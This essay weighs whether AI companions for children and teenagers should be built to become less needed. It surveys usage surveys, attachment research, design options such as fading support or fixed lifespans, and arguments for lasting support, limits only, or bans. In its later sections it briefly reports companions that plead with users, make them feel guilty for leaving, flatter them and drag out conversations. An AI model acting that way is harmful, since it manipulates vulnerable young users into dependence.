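# Should AI companions for young people aim to become less needed?

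## AI companions for young people and what needing one less would mean

An AI companion is a chatbot, app or toy that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, whether or not its maker built it for that. Some are built for it, such as Replika, launched in 2017, where a user talks to a custom-made friend or partner, and Character.AI, where users create and chat with fictional people, celebrities and anime figures. Others, such as ChatGPT, are general assistants that some people come to treat as confidants. Children and teenagers use both kinds, and adults disagree about what these products should do for them. Some researchers propose that a companion for young people should work towards being needed less, as a good teacher or parent does.

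### What makes a chatbot feel like company

Chatbots go back to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built ELIZA. Today's companions hold attention far better, largely because of their memory, persona and constant availability. With memory, a companion stores details from earlier conversations and brings them up again, so on Thursday it can ask about the maths test a girl mentioned on Monday. A persona is a name and a consistent manner, often one the user has picked. Constant availability means the companion always answers, even at two in the morning.

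Human friends are less convenient than AI companions. The psychologist Elizabeth Englander, in Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?*, points out that a friend can be tired, crabby or boring, and that children learn from having to work around it. A companion is hardly ever jealous and never sulks. It also never drops anyone for a new best friend, so it gives no practice in getting over that. Englander cites a Stanford study of students who used Replika, in which 90% found their companion "humanlike".

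In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies of problematic AI use, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) name constant availability, non-judgmental replies, lack of friction and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it) as the features that foster attachment. Some young people may be more drawn to AI companions than others. Gong and Li (2026), in *The adaptive ecological trap*, cite research in which adolescents found a warm, personified AI more appealing than one that was open about being a machine, particularly if their relationships with people were poor.

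Like companion apps, ChatGPT is available at all hours and can remember earlier conversations, and young people bring personal matters to it. A 15-year-old in Texas who was frightened of failing a chemistry test told NPR (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026) that he "kept asking ChatGPT" whether he would be OK. Dagnino and colleagues warn that people who start using an assistant for practical tasks may gradually come to use it emotionally without noticing. A definition of AI companions that covered only purpose-built apps would leave out these users.

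*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. This seems to suggest that few people use ChatGPT for these purposes, but the figure measures messages, and the share of users could be much higher. For example, a teenager who sends fifty homework questions and one message about a quarrel with a friend would match that average almost exactly.

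### How many young people use one

Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. In the largest recent survey, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), a 404 Media report, puts the sample at more than 16,000. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the same survey, gives 15,925 and dates the fieldwork to between 28 May and 21 August 2026.

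Gallup found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault also describes the 33% as young people who "had an AI companion", which is a stronger claim, because someone who used AI as a companion for a week may not have one now. The 33% is therefore safer to treat as an upper limit on lasting relationships than as a count of them. Not everyone with an AI friend rated the relationship as high in quality. Almost half of the Australians did, compared with 12% of the Poles.

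For younger children the main source is Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that campaigns on children's online safety. Its October 2026 census of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 produced the widely repeated finding that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used "an AI chatbot or companion" (reported by NPR and carried by Oregon Public Broadcasting). This figure covers chatbot use of any kind, so it includes a child who has only asked a chatbot about fractions. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), Common Sense Media's own account, shows use rising with age, from 36% at 9 to 55% at 11 and 73% at 13, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Most of this use is probably not companionship. Only 15% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% of all respondents named ChatGPT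 as the one platform they couldn't live without.

Common Sense Media's earlier survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (March 2026), is more relevant. It found that 37% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Since 86% of the sample used AI, that is just under a third of all the children surveyed. A quarter of those who had confided in AI said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do.

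Common Sense Media asked teenagers about AI companions by name in a 2025 survey. According to Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey report, respondents saw a definition that included chatting about one's day, talking through feelings, customising a digital companion and role-playing with characters, but excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions. Englander reports that, under this definition, 72% of teenagers had used a companion and 33% had a relationship or friendship with one.

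Other surveys had a different scope. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers a poll by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. The Jed Foundation, a US mental health group, asked about schoolwork, companionship and distress, and published its results in *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). Two British studies asked only about mental health. Sandle (2026) reports on adolescents in England in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, and Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) covers research from the University of Bath.

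| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, October 2026 (Youth AI Safety Institute) | US, 9 to 12 | Any use of "an AI chatbot or companion" | Almost half |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 (Common Sense Media) | US, 9 to 17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 (Scientific American) | US teenagers | A relationship or friendship with a companion | 33% |
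| Gallup, 2026 (Gault) | 16 countries, 15 to 22 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Young Life, 2026 (Crossmap News) | 11 countries, adolescents and young adults | Saying they have an AI companion | More than a third |
| Jed Foundation, 2026 (NPR) | US students, 9 to 17 | Using AI for schoolwork and also for company or when distressed | Nearly two-thirds |
| Jed Foundation, 2026 (The Jed Foundation) | US middle and high school students | Using AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |
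| University of Bath, 2026 (Times Higher Education) | Students | Turning to AI for mental health help | One in four |
| English study, 2026 (Sandle) | Adolescents in England | Using chatbots for mental health support | Nearly 3% |

Several of these figures are close to a third, which is partly coincidence, since the surveys counted different things in different age groups. The English figure differs from the others, and the wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. A boy who asks a chatbot whether he will get through his exams would tell the Jed Foundation that he had used it while anxious, but he might well not call that mental health support.

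### Use, reliance, attachment and dependence

Researchers have not agreed on terms for how people come to need an AI companion. Across 37 studies, Dagnino and colleagues found researchers using "reliance", "dependence" and "addiction" interchangeably, and one study that set out to examine reliance actually examined emotional bonding. These terms need to be defined before anyone can argue about them.

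Use means any contact with a companion. A 17-year-old in Massachusetts told NPR that she has a chatbot help her put her tasks in order when she has too many. Reliance means turning to the companion to handle a feeling, a decision or a social problem. The boy with the chemistry test was relying on ChatGPT for reassurance, and that kind of reliance can be harmless or even useful. Attachment is an emotional bond with the companion itself. An attached child might say good night to the same character every evening and miss it on a school trip, but still sleep, study and see friends much as before. Dependence is reliance that the user struggles to control or that damages sleep, school or relationships. An example is a girl who means to stop at ten but is still typing at one, and lies to her parents about it.

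Gong and Li make a similar distinction in their interviews with 38 Chinese secondary school students. They consider students dependent if they go to AI first, find it hard to cut down and see some part of their life suffer. They don't count frequent use alone as dependence, and they accept that someone can be attached to a chatbot without any impairment.

These distinctions affect how to interpret the survey figures. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* cites the 2025 Common Sense survey's finding that 80% of companion users still spent more time with their real-life friends, so most use is evidently milder than dependence. In the March 2026 survey, 20% of young AI users and 42% of daily users said that a month without AI would be hard. Laura Zimmermann, in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, treats this as a warning sign, and it may be one.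 But the question covered all kinds of AI, including homework tools, and expecting a month without AI to be hard is a weaker sign of dependence than losing control or losing sleep.

Hardly anyone defends dependence on AI companions. People disagree about whether a companion should also try to reduce reliance and attachment that do no visible damage.

### Four ways of using a companion less

Suppose a 14-year-old messages an AI companion every night in March about fights with her friends, and by June writes once a fortnight. The company's records show a steep fall in her use, which could have at least four different causes.

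She may be coping better. She now sorts out some of the fights herself and takes the bad ones to her aunt. Her unaided ability (what she can do without the companion, alone or with other people) has grown. Going to her aunt counts fully, because the proposal doesn't ask teenagers to manage by themselves. Of the four outcomes, this is the only one the proposal aims for.

A young person who uses a companion less may have moved to another app. The Texan 15-year-old uses both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and lately prefers Gemini, so someone looking only at ChatGPT's logs could conclude that he needs a chatbot less. Young people may also replace a chatbot with something else. In Gallup's survey, six in ten often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely.

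A young person who stops using a companion may have given up looking for help. A bad exchange can put her off a chatbot without leading her to talk to anyone else. In the March 2026 survey, 17% of the children who used chatbots had seen something there that felt wrong for their age, and 53% of those had not told a trusted adult. Some have few people to tell. Gallup found that what stood out among young people with no close friendships, online or in person, was the lack of a trusted adult outside the family. If a girl in that position stops writing to her companion, the drop in use is a bad sign.

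Finally, she may have lost access because her parents took her phone or the company ended access, as Character.AI did in November 2025 when it stopped offering open-ended chat to minors. Her use then drops whether or not her need has changed.

People who lose access to AI sometimes turn to one another instead, which is easy to mistake for coping better. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. People in the two-week group described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. They did this because AI was off limits, so the change does not show whether they had become better at handling problems. The trial's main outcomes were loneliness and social contact.

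### Growing out of help, and the rival views

The case for a companion that makes itself less necessary draws on three ideas from teaching and child psychology. Scaffolding is help fitted to what a learner can almost do alone, such as a parent's hand hovering behind a child on a bicycle. Fading is gradually reducing that help as the learner improves. A transitional object is something, such as a blanket or toy, that comforts a young child when the parent is absent.

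People already apply some of this language to companions. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* suggests that products built around young people's wellbeing could offer "helpful scaffolding" for personal and social problems, and criticizes many companies for trying to increase time spent online instead.

The first of the four views compared here is that a companion should aim to be outgrown, by helping young people build abilities they can use without it and then stepping back. The second is that it should offer lasting support, because people do not normally try to outgrow their friends. The third is that companions need only limits, such as on harmful content or late-night use, and that young people and their families should decide how much to rely on them. The fourth is that minors should not be allowed AI companions at all. Common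 Sense Media holds this last view. In a press release, Common Sense Media (2025) backed legislation to ban the products for minors, and its 2026 publication, *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI*, calls AI companionship "not safe for anyone under 18".

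## The case for a companion that aims to be outgrown

Paediatricians, psychologists and computer scientists have each supplied part of the case for a companion that young people outgrow. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Adolescents must learn to manage their feelings and their close relationships.
2. They learn this by practising with other people.
3. A companion that is always available can take the place of that practice.
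4. Parents and teachers have reasons to step back as a child grows up. Nothing makes a companion step back unless its designers build that in.
5. Designers should therefore build companions that step back.

Few people would deny that adolescents need to learn this. The later steps of the argument are easier to dispute. What "stepping back" should mean depends partly on how teenagers normally come to rely less on their parents.

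### How comfort moves from parents to friends

According to psychologists, attachment to another person can provide closeness, comfort in distress (a "safe haven") and a "secure base", someone a person can always count on and so can venture away from. In a study published in 1994, Cindy Hazan and Debra Zeifman examined whom children and adolescents aged 6 to 17 turned to for each of these. *Attachment and Images of Parents and of the Romantic Partner*, a later study of young Russians, reports Hazan and Zeifman's figures. Among 6- to 7-year-olds, 53% preferred other children to their parents for closeness. About 63% of 11- to 14-year-olds preferred peers for comfort, but only 40% of 15- to 17-year-olds preferred them as a secure base. In 1997 Chris Fraley and Keith Davis found the same order among 20-year-olds, with closeness shifting from parents to peers first and the secure base last.

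Young adults still rely on their parents for some kinds of support. In *Attachment networks in young adults*, Carli, Alì and colleagues (2024) asked 405 Italians, aged 21 on average, to list the people they relied on, and scored each kind of person out of 15. For comfort, friends averaged 10.1 and mothers 6.6. As a secure base, or someone to count on, mothers averaged 9.7, compared with 6.7 for fathers and 6.2 for friends.

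Teenagers still need comfort as they grow up, but they turn to other people for it. This fits the proposal's aim of having a girl talk to her aunt about her quarrels instead of dealing with them alone.

The right timing is harder to work out. Some psychologists suspect that relying on peers too early is risky, because early friendships and romances are less likely to last. *Longitudinal Associations Between Adolescents' Attachment Preferences for Parents and Peers* (Umemura, Xu and Lacinová, 2026) tested this idea by following 215 Czech pupils, aged 11 to 18 at the start, for nearly two years. Pupils who leaned more on their mothers went on to have fewer behaviour problems, according to their parents. But pupils who leaned more on friends went on to have fewer emotional and peer problems, according to their teachers, the opposite of what the study had predicted. Age made no detectable difference.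 All the pupils attended schools that prepare students for university, so the results may not hold for other teenagers.

Designers could not use this evidence to pick an age at which a companion should start steering teenagers from their parents towards their friends. It would also be a mistake to assume that teenagers should outgrow their parents' support. *Adolescent Attachment Profiles Are Associated With Mental Health and Risk-Taking Behavior* concludes that support from friends and romantic partners "cannot replace parental security", even in late adolescence.

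### Practice with people, and what can displace it

Childhood friendships seem to matter later. Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues (2025) examined how the quality of people's childhood relationships predicted their attachment in adulthood. Nautilus' *Childhood Friends, Not Moms, Shape Attachment Styles Most* reports that early friendships accounted for 4% of the variation in how anxious adults were about their partners and best friends, and 10 to 11% of the variation in how much they avoided closeness with them. Dugan attributes this to first friendships at school, where children "practice give-and-take dynamics". The effects are modest, and they could have another explanation, since an easygoing child may find both school friendships and adult relationships easier.

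Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (2026), argue that chatbots threaten this practice. If a chatbot is always available and always supportive, a teenager can avoid being vulnerable with other people, and so misses experiences that build trust, resilience and social competence. They want products for young people to "build skills, not dependence". Their article is a short opinion piece in a medical journal, and they acknowledge that research on the topic is limited. The study they cite on loneliness and emotional dependence looked at adults.

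Companions can also add to young people's social practice. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) cites research linking adolescents' companion use to avoidance and social withdrawal, but also describes companions as a low-pressure place to rehearse difficult situations. A boy who rehearses an apology with a companion and then makes it to his brother gets more practice than he would have otherwise, but he gets less if he feels better after telling the companion about the quarrel and never raises it with his brother. Supporters of companions that aim to be outgrown need only show that companion use displaces practice for some young people, but their case gets weaker as more teenagers go on to have the conversations they rehearse.

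### Relationships without an ending

Parents get tired, have other things to do and usually hope that their children will one day leave home. Teachers get a new class every year. An AI companion can carry on indefinitely. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "absence of natural endpoints for relationships".

They trace this trait partly to the fact that software doesn't age, and partly to companies' interest in keeping users. They also suggest that short product cycles give designers little chance to see what happens late in a relationship. Another possible cause is that designers give users what they want in the moment, even when users would want something different on reflection. They compare this to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but is also trying to quit. Similarly, a teenager may want her companion to answer at one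 in the morning and also wish that it wouldn't. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) also warns that a tool made for teenagers can "drift into intimacy" if its default settings reward frequent use, agreement and attachment.

Knox and colleagues worry most that users will find it hard to leave a companion. They quote a Replika user who felt responsible for the companion and wanted to be sure it was "able to go on without me". They expect guilt like this to reduce people's autonomy and take up their time and money, and they suggest several ways to prevent it. A companion could become more independent over time and do less to encourage dependence. It could come to prefer long periods of downtime, or its story could end, as with some Tamagotchi virtual pets that grow up, find a partner and leave.

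This comes closer than the other proposals to a companion designed to be outgrown, but here the companion is the one that grows more independent. It could become more aloof each month while the teenager learned nothing. Relieving guilt and teaching a teenager to handle a quarrel are also separate goals, and a design could achieve only one of them.

Knox and colleagues describe their causal claims as speculative hypotheses for others to test. Their case also depends partly on their definition of harm, which counts a companion as harmful if a more responsibly designed one would have left people better off. They concede that human relationships often end painfully, and that such endings may be no less harmful than a companion that never leaves. However, they hold that one better alternative is enough to establish harm, and the alternative they offer is a companion with healthy endings. Supporters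 of such a companion still have to show that it would leave young people better off.

Some users drift away from their companions without any help from designers. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one person compared a companion to "a successful therapy" that was no longer needed. Another, who had married, used theirs less than before but still liked to check on it, "like a little zoo that lives in my computer". Others became more involved, such as a participant who created a character to help with a new healthcare job and gradually began talking to it about other things. The marriage and the healthcare job suggest that at least two of these users were adults, and Radesky and colleagues point out that teenagers have weaker impulse control. Still, these accounts show that a relationship with no built-in ending can end anyway. Designing companions to become less needed matters most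 for the young people who would not step back by themselves.

Existing safeguards are unlikely to help young people who come to rely on a companion. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares how parents and teenagers discuss companions on Reddit, points out that content filters and age gates can't catch emotional reliance. A conversation may contain nothing objectionable and still be the fifth that evening about the same worry. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed users over time, recommends that designers expect reliance to deepen and that they pace a companion's responses accordingly. Both papers support the view that reliance is partly a design problem. But parents or legislators could also make a companion less available, so this doesn't establish that the companion itself must step back.

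### What young adults asked for

In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 young adults in the United States to imagine how a responsible chatbot would help them cope with difficult emotions. They recruited people aged 18 to 25 through a university mailing list and Reddit, though the youngest participant was 20. All 17 had mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety and depression on a short screening questionnaire, and the researchers excluded people who might need immediate clinical help.

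Each interview took about an hour on Zoom. Participants first described how they coped and how they used chatbots. They then picked two of four scenarios and arranged cards on an online whiteboard to show what AI should do and what it should leave to friends, family or professionals. Three of the scenarios covered telling someone close about a mental health problem, handling a conflict, and finding professional care or making good use of it. In the fourth, the user wanted to get better at dealing with difficult emotions, and the chatbot was part of a learning plan "intended to help you need it less over time".

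For that last scenario, participants wanted exercises, role play and daily habits, including materials to use offline. A 24-year-old woman wanted the AI to invent situations and assess her responses, because "you don't know what you are not good at". Participants expected the chatbot to do less as their skills grew. One man compared this to taking the training wheels off a bicycle, after which the AI could "slowly just step away". Another participant imagined it withdrawing as she got better at handling recurring situations.

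Most participants preferred a gradual withdrawal. The exception was a 22-year-old woman who thought the chatbot should perhaps stop responding when she kept asking the same question. That might suit someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance, since another answer could reinforce the habit. But a person may also repeat a question because the problem is getting worse and nobody else has noticed. Another participant, discussing professional care, wanted a chatbot to tell him, when he repeated himself, that he had been having the same thoughts for some time. A companion for 13-year-olds would have to distinguish a habit of seeking reassurance from a worsening problem, because silence would be dangerous for some of them.

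In the other scenarios, participants mostly wanted help dealing with people. They wanted to work out what to say to their families, calm down before an argument or prepare for a therapy appointment. Liu and Ishfaq conclude that AI should be "in the loop of human relationships", helping people engage with others and manage their own emotions.

The participants' experiences with existing chatbots were more mixed. One man had used ChatGPT's agreement to support his side of a dispute. The woman who wanted the chatbot to stop answering had used one to research her medication, later stopped taking the medication, and did not think she had told her doctor that her research involved a chatbot. Getting useful support also took skill. One participant had to warn the chatbot which advice would make her feel worse before she described her problem. A teenager who can't yet do that may get poorer help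 and need it for longer.

A study of 17 people can show a range of wishes, but not how common they are or whether granting them would work. The scenario described a chatbot meant to be needed less, which partly prompted participants' support for it stepping away. Participants also only imagined using the chatbot, and someone who likes the idea of it stepping away when asked on a Zoom call may feel differently at midnight after a break-up.

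The findings are an even weaker guide to minors, because they come from interviews with adults. A 24-year-old can usually book her own therapy appointment and choose whom to confide in, but a 13-year-old may need a parent's help to see a therapist, even if she wants to talk about that parent. She may also be worse at judging when she is ready for less help. The interviews are of very little use for understanding younger children, such as a six-year-old with a talking toy.

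### Three versions of the proposal

A companion that aims to be outgrown could gradually reduce its help with one skill at a time, gradually wind down the whole relationship, or have a fixed lifespan from the start. Someone could reasonably accept one of these approaches and reject the others.

Gökçe Şahin, writing for the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in AI, recommends that children's learning tools offer hints before complete answers and gradually reduce their support as the child's skill grows. A companion chatbot could work the same way. If it used to write a 14-year-old's messages to her friends, it might start asking for her own draft first, and later only ask how the conversation went. It could still help with something new, such as her first job interview, and chat about films.

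This version is close to what Liu and Ishfaq's participants described, and it follows most directly from the argument about practice. It depends on the companion correctly judging what she can do, and it may not reduce her attachment. She could learn to settle every quarrel herself and still be unable to sleep without saying good night to the companion.

Letting the whole relationship fade would deal with attachment more directly. Conversations would become rarer, shorter or less intimate on every subject, much as Knox and colleagues suggest in describing relationships that naturally wane. But a lonely teenager may experience this as one more friend losing interest. Research on attachment gives this approach only limited support, since parents usually become less central without disappearing. A companion that did the same would stop being the first one a teenager turned to, but would still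 answer when she came back.

A companion with a fixed lifespan would end on a date the user knew from the beginning, such as the last day of the school year. No one would have to judge whether she was ready, and parents could easily check that the company had kept its word. But the date would be fixed regardless of how she was doing, and might fall in the week her parents separated. Knox and colleagues expect that users who have bonded with a companion might object vehemently to its programmed death. Knowing the date in advance might soften the loss, or might give a worried child something else to dread.

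## The case for lasting support, for limits only, and for no companions at all

Every version of the proposal assumes that a young person should come to need a companion less. People who favour lasting support reject that assumption. Those who want only limits think a company should not pursue that aim, and those who want no companions for minors think a child should never have started using one.

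### Friendship is not a course of treatment

Adults rely on spouses, siblings and old friends for life. A patient who still needs the same therapist after thirty years may have had poor treatment, but nobody thinks a friendship has failed because the friends still need each other. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, describes the best kind of friendship as "good for its own sake". If she is right, it would be odd to judge a friendship by how soon the friends could do without each other.

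Tiberius's definition also counts against AI companions, because it requires people who care about each other, and chatbots don't care about anyone. Other philosophers are more permissive. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) cites John Danaher's 2019 defence of robot friendship and Sven Nyholm's more cautious view that relationships with robots can be genuine but asymmetric. Fu and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, reach a similar position about adolescents. They place caring relationships on a spectrum from people to animals to nature and objects, and call a teenager's bond with an AI "psychologically real and ethically asymmetric". Their framework is untested, but it suggests that lasting support doesn't require the companion to be a true friend. Parents don't usually expect a child to outgrow a dog, for example, although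 a dog would also fail Tiberius's definition.

In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that there are not enough people to listen to everyone who is lonely, day after day, so refusing to explore AI companionship can begin to feel "almost cruel". Knox and colleagues, who are mostly critical of companions, cite a study in which talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did.

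However, Bloom mainly has old people in mind. He compares loneliness to hunger, because the pain pushes people to text a friend or try harder with the people they know. For someone with dementia, who can't act on that pain, he thinks loneliness is just suffering and a chatbot that relieves it is humane. This argument covers a teenager only if she can't act on her loneliness either. Bloom worries that young people would lose something essential if companions numbed their loneliness. In Nautilus' *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he adds that flattering chatbots may do psychological damage, particularly to the young, who don't improve without pushback.

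Some teenagers may be in that position. Under the proposal, a girl would ideally take her worst quarrels to her aunt, but she may not have an aunt, or her aunt may tell her father everything. One teenager quoted in WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* used the app for comfort "when I can't talk to my friends or therapist". A participant in *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of young adults, valued permanence: "AI won't break up with you."

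Many users who want to keep their companions would accept some restrictions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* paraphrases Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from teenagers. One poster said an app had helped their mental health but was now off limits because of their age. Another wanted sensible limits for younger users and no sexual material, but not a complete ban. Chinese users made similar arguments in 2026, when several companies restricted or withdrew companions as new national rules came in. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, analysed 89 posts and their replies on the social media platform RedNote. One user argued that people may turn to AI because they have no other emotional support, so removing it leaves them with even less. Others said they would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges, and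 some users proposed stronger protection for minors. These users' ages are unknown, and people who want to keep their own companions don't necessarily want a 12-year-old to have one.

### The needs behind the use

Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation associated with Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, helps explain why taking a companion away may solve little. According to the theory, people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to thrive. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) and *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) both define autonomy as experiencing one's actions as willing and one's own. Competence is feeling effective and able to meet the demands of a situation, and relatedness is feeling connected to others.

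A boy who talks to a companion every night might be meeting all three needs. He sits alone at lunch, and the companion gives him company. It helps him reply to the class group chat without embarrassing himself, and he can use it without asking his parents. If they delete the app, he still has nobody to sit with. He may then find a friend or a worse app. Fading has the same weakness if it only reduces contact, because he would still sit alone at lunch if he talked to the companion weekly instead of nightly.

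The theory also distinguishes autonomy from independence. Someone can willingly rely on another person throughout life and still be autonomous. But a company that reduces a boy's contact with his companion because it has judged him ready may make him feel less in control of his own life. Some evidence from human relationships suggests that people become more independent when others accept their dependence.

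None of this shows that companions meet these needs well. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that chatbots supported all three needs, but that users often came to feel competent by talking to the AI, without professional expertise behind it. Research cited in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* found that students in settings with AI felt more autonomous and competent, but gained much less in relatedness, the need a companion is meant to meet. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults linked dependence on chatbots to a decline in their own abilities. Most of this evidence is about coursework or general assistants, so it applies only indirectly to companions.

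Self-determination theory therefore gives a good reason not to remove a companion without doing anything more for the boy. But the theory doesn't imply that a companion is better than a friend at lunch, and supporters of fading can use it too, as long as their design helps him find such a friend.

### Aids that people keep for life

Some disabled and autistic people may need a companion in the way that others need a wheelchair, which nobody would design to slow down over time so that its user learned to walk. A rule that every companion must gradually withdraw its support would treat these people's need as a failure to progress.

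Autistic people already use many kinds of non-human support. In *Autism Supports for comfort, care and connection*, Rose and Lupton asked autistic Australians about the supports they rely on, including those for social connection, sensory difficulties and recovery from burnout. *I use ChatGPT to humanize my words* (2026) cites research in which autistic employees relied on a chatbot to handle relationships at work. *Neurodivergence and GenAI* (2025), an essay from the University of Technology Sydney, argues that schools and clinics should adapt to support that is "ambient, flexible and user-led" instead of defending services that people struggle to get into. Those services can miss people for decades. Elías López, profiled in Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, spent most of his childhood in Mexico City alone and was not diagnosed with autism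 until he was 30.

An autistic teenager may also be lonely because his classmates shut him out. A companion that stepped back once he had practised enough conversations would wrongly treat his social skills as the cause.

Supporters of fading can reply that help should shrink only as ability grows. If a boy never learns to detect sarcasm, the companion should keep explaining it to him at 17 and at 40. The wheelchair comparison is therefore a strong objection to winding down a whole relationship or ending it on a fixed date, but a weak objection to reducing help one skill at a time. The companion would still have to distinguish a permanent need from a habit, and the people it misjudged might be the least able to complain.

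Disability can also be a reason for more caution. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, a guide for families and carers, warns that people with autism or intellectual disabilities may be more susceptible to manipulation and dependency, and may come to want fewer relationships with people. Nobody has tested companions as permanent aids, so it is too generous to call them that, but the warning doesn't show that these people should lose their companions.

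### A friend that belongs to a company

Lasting support depends on the companion staying available, which the person relying on it can't control. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* points out that what feels like one companion is usually a bundle of models, instructions, filters and memory systems, each of which the company can change separately. The paper considers it wrong that a company can change what a user is in a relationship with without having to answer for it within that relationship. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that deep reliance on an assistant is risky unless its developers commit to maintaining the service on fair terms. The warning is about assistants that manage people's schedules and plans, but it seems at least as apt for a companion that is a teenager's only confidant.

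Companions may also discourage people from leaving, which would worry parents if a human friend did it to their 15-year-old. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that kept expressing needs, including one that repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved him. A Reddit user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real.

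The teenagers with the fewest alternatives to AI companions may also be the most easily attracted to them. *I am here for you* (2025) found that chatbots with a warm, relational style appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. Users also have to give little in return. Some of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) described relationships in which they could focus almost entirely on their own needs, which is poor preparation for living with a flatmate or spouse.

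Defenders of lasting support could answer that these are faults of existing products. A better companion would never plead, and its maker would guarantee the service for years. The two sides would then be quite close, because a companion that became less central without disappearing would give each side much of what it wants. They would still disagree about whether the companion should nudge a contented teenager towards other people.

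### Limits only

To help a girl outgrow her companion, a company would have to judge how she is developing and act on that judgment. Many parents would not want that. Families also disagree about what a 15-year-old should be able to decide alone, and about whether she should take a problem to a friend, a priest or her mother. It is much less intrusive to prevent known harms, for instance by blocking sexual content and directing a child who mentions suicide to a crisis line.

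The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, takes this approach. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, its most detailed statement, recommends that:

- devices let parents mark an account as a child's, so that apps can block age-restricted content without checking everyone's age;
- parents be able to set time limits, switch off rewards for frequent use and restrict flattering language;
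- companies have procedures for conversations about suicide;
- chatbots disclose paid content.

Ambrose argues that parents should decide, because a feature that harms one child "may be valuable for another". Ambrose also argues that a legal duty to protect children from harm would be too vague, and that companies afraid of lawsuits would restrict helpful conversations about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality. If so, a duty to make children more capable would be even vaguer. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) adds that bans would cut young people off from support that is available at any hour and from a safe place to explore who they are.

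People who favour limits disagree about which ones. Ambrose opposes government time caps because children can open a second account, and expects most users to ignore warning labels. A bill summarised in the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) would include limits on time and memory. An article in The Fulcrum proposes making chatbots for under-18s impersonal by default, so that nobody could mistake one for a person. This would go much further than a time limit, because it would remove part of what makes a chatbot feel like company.

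Limits are also easier to check than developmental goals. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, lists flattery, prolonging conversations and making it hard to disengage among the design features associated with emotional harm. An inspector could say goodbye to a chatbot a hundred times and count how often it tried to keep talking, but would need far longer to find out whether the chatbot had helped anyone grow up. Although the commission found little evidence of general causal links between design features and harm, it recommended legislation, partly because voluntary commitments by social media companies had largely failed.

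Supporters of fading can accept all these limits and still doubt that they are enough. Parental controls can fail even in careful families. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* describes a lawsuit brought by a Texas mother on behalf of her autistic son. The parents had banned social media and blocked apps rated above 12+, but the App Store rated Character.AI 12+, and he downloaded it at 15 without their knowledge. Within months he had stopped talking and lost twenty pounds. His parents searched his phone and found nothing. These are allegations, and they don't prove that the app caused his decline. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, in a tip sheet from the nonprofit Children and Screens, compares relying on parental controls to "Whack-a-Mole".

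Reliance can also grow within a time limit. A girl allowed twenty minutes a day might spend all of them asking her AI companion what to say to her friends, and be no better at working it out herself after a year.

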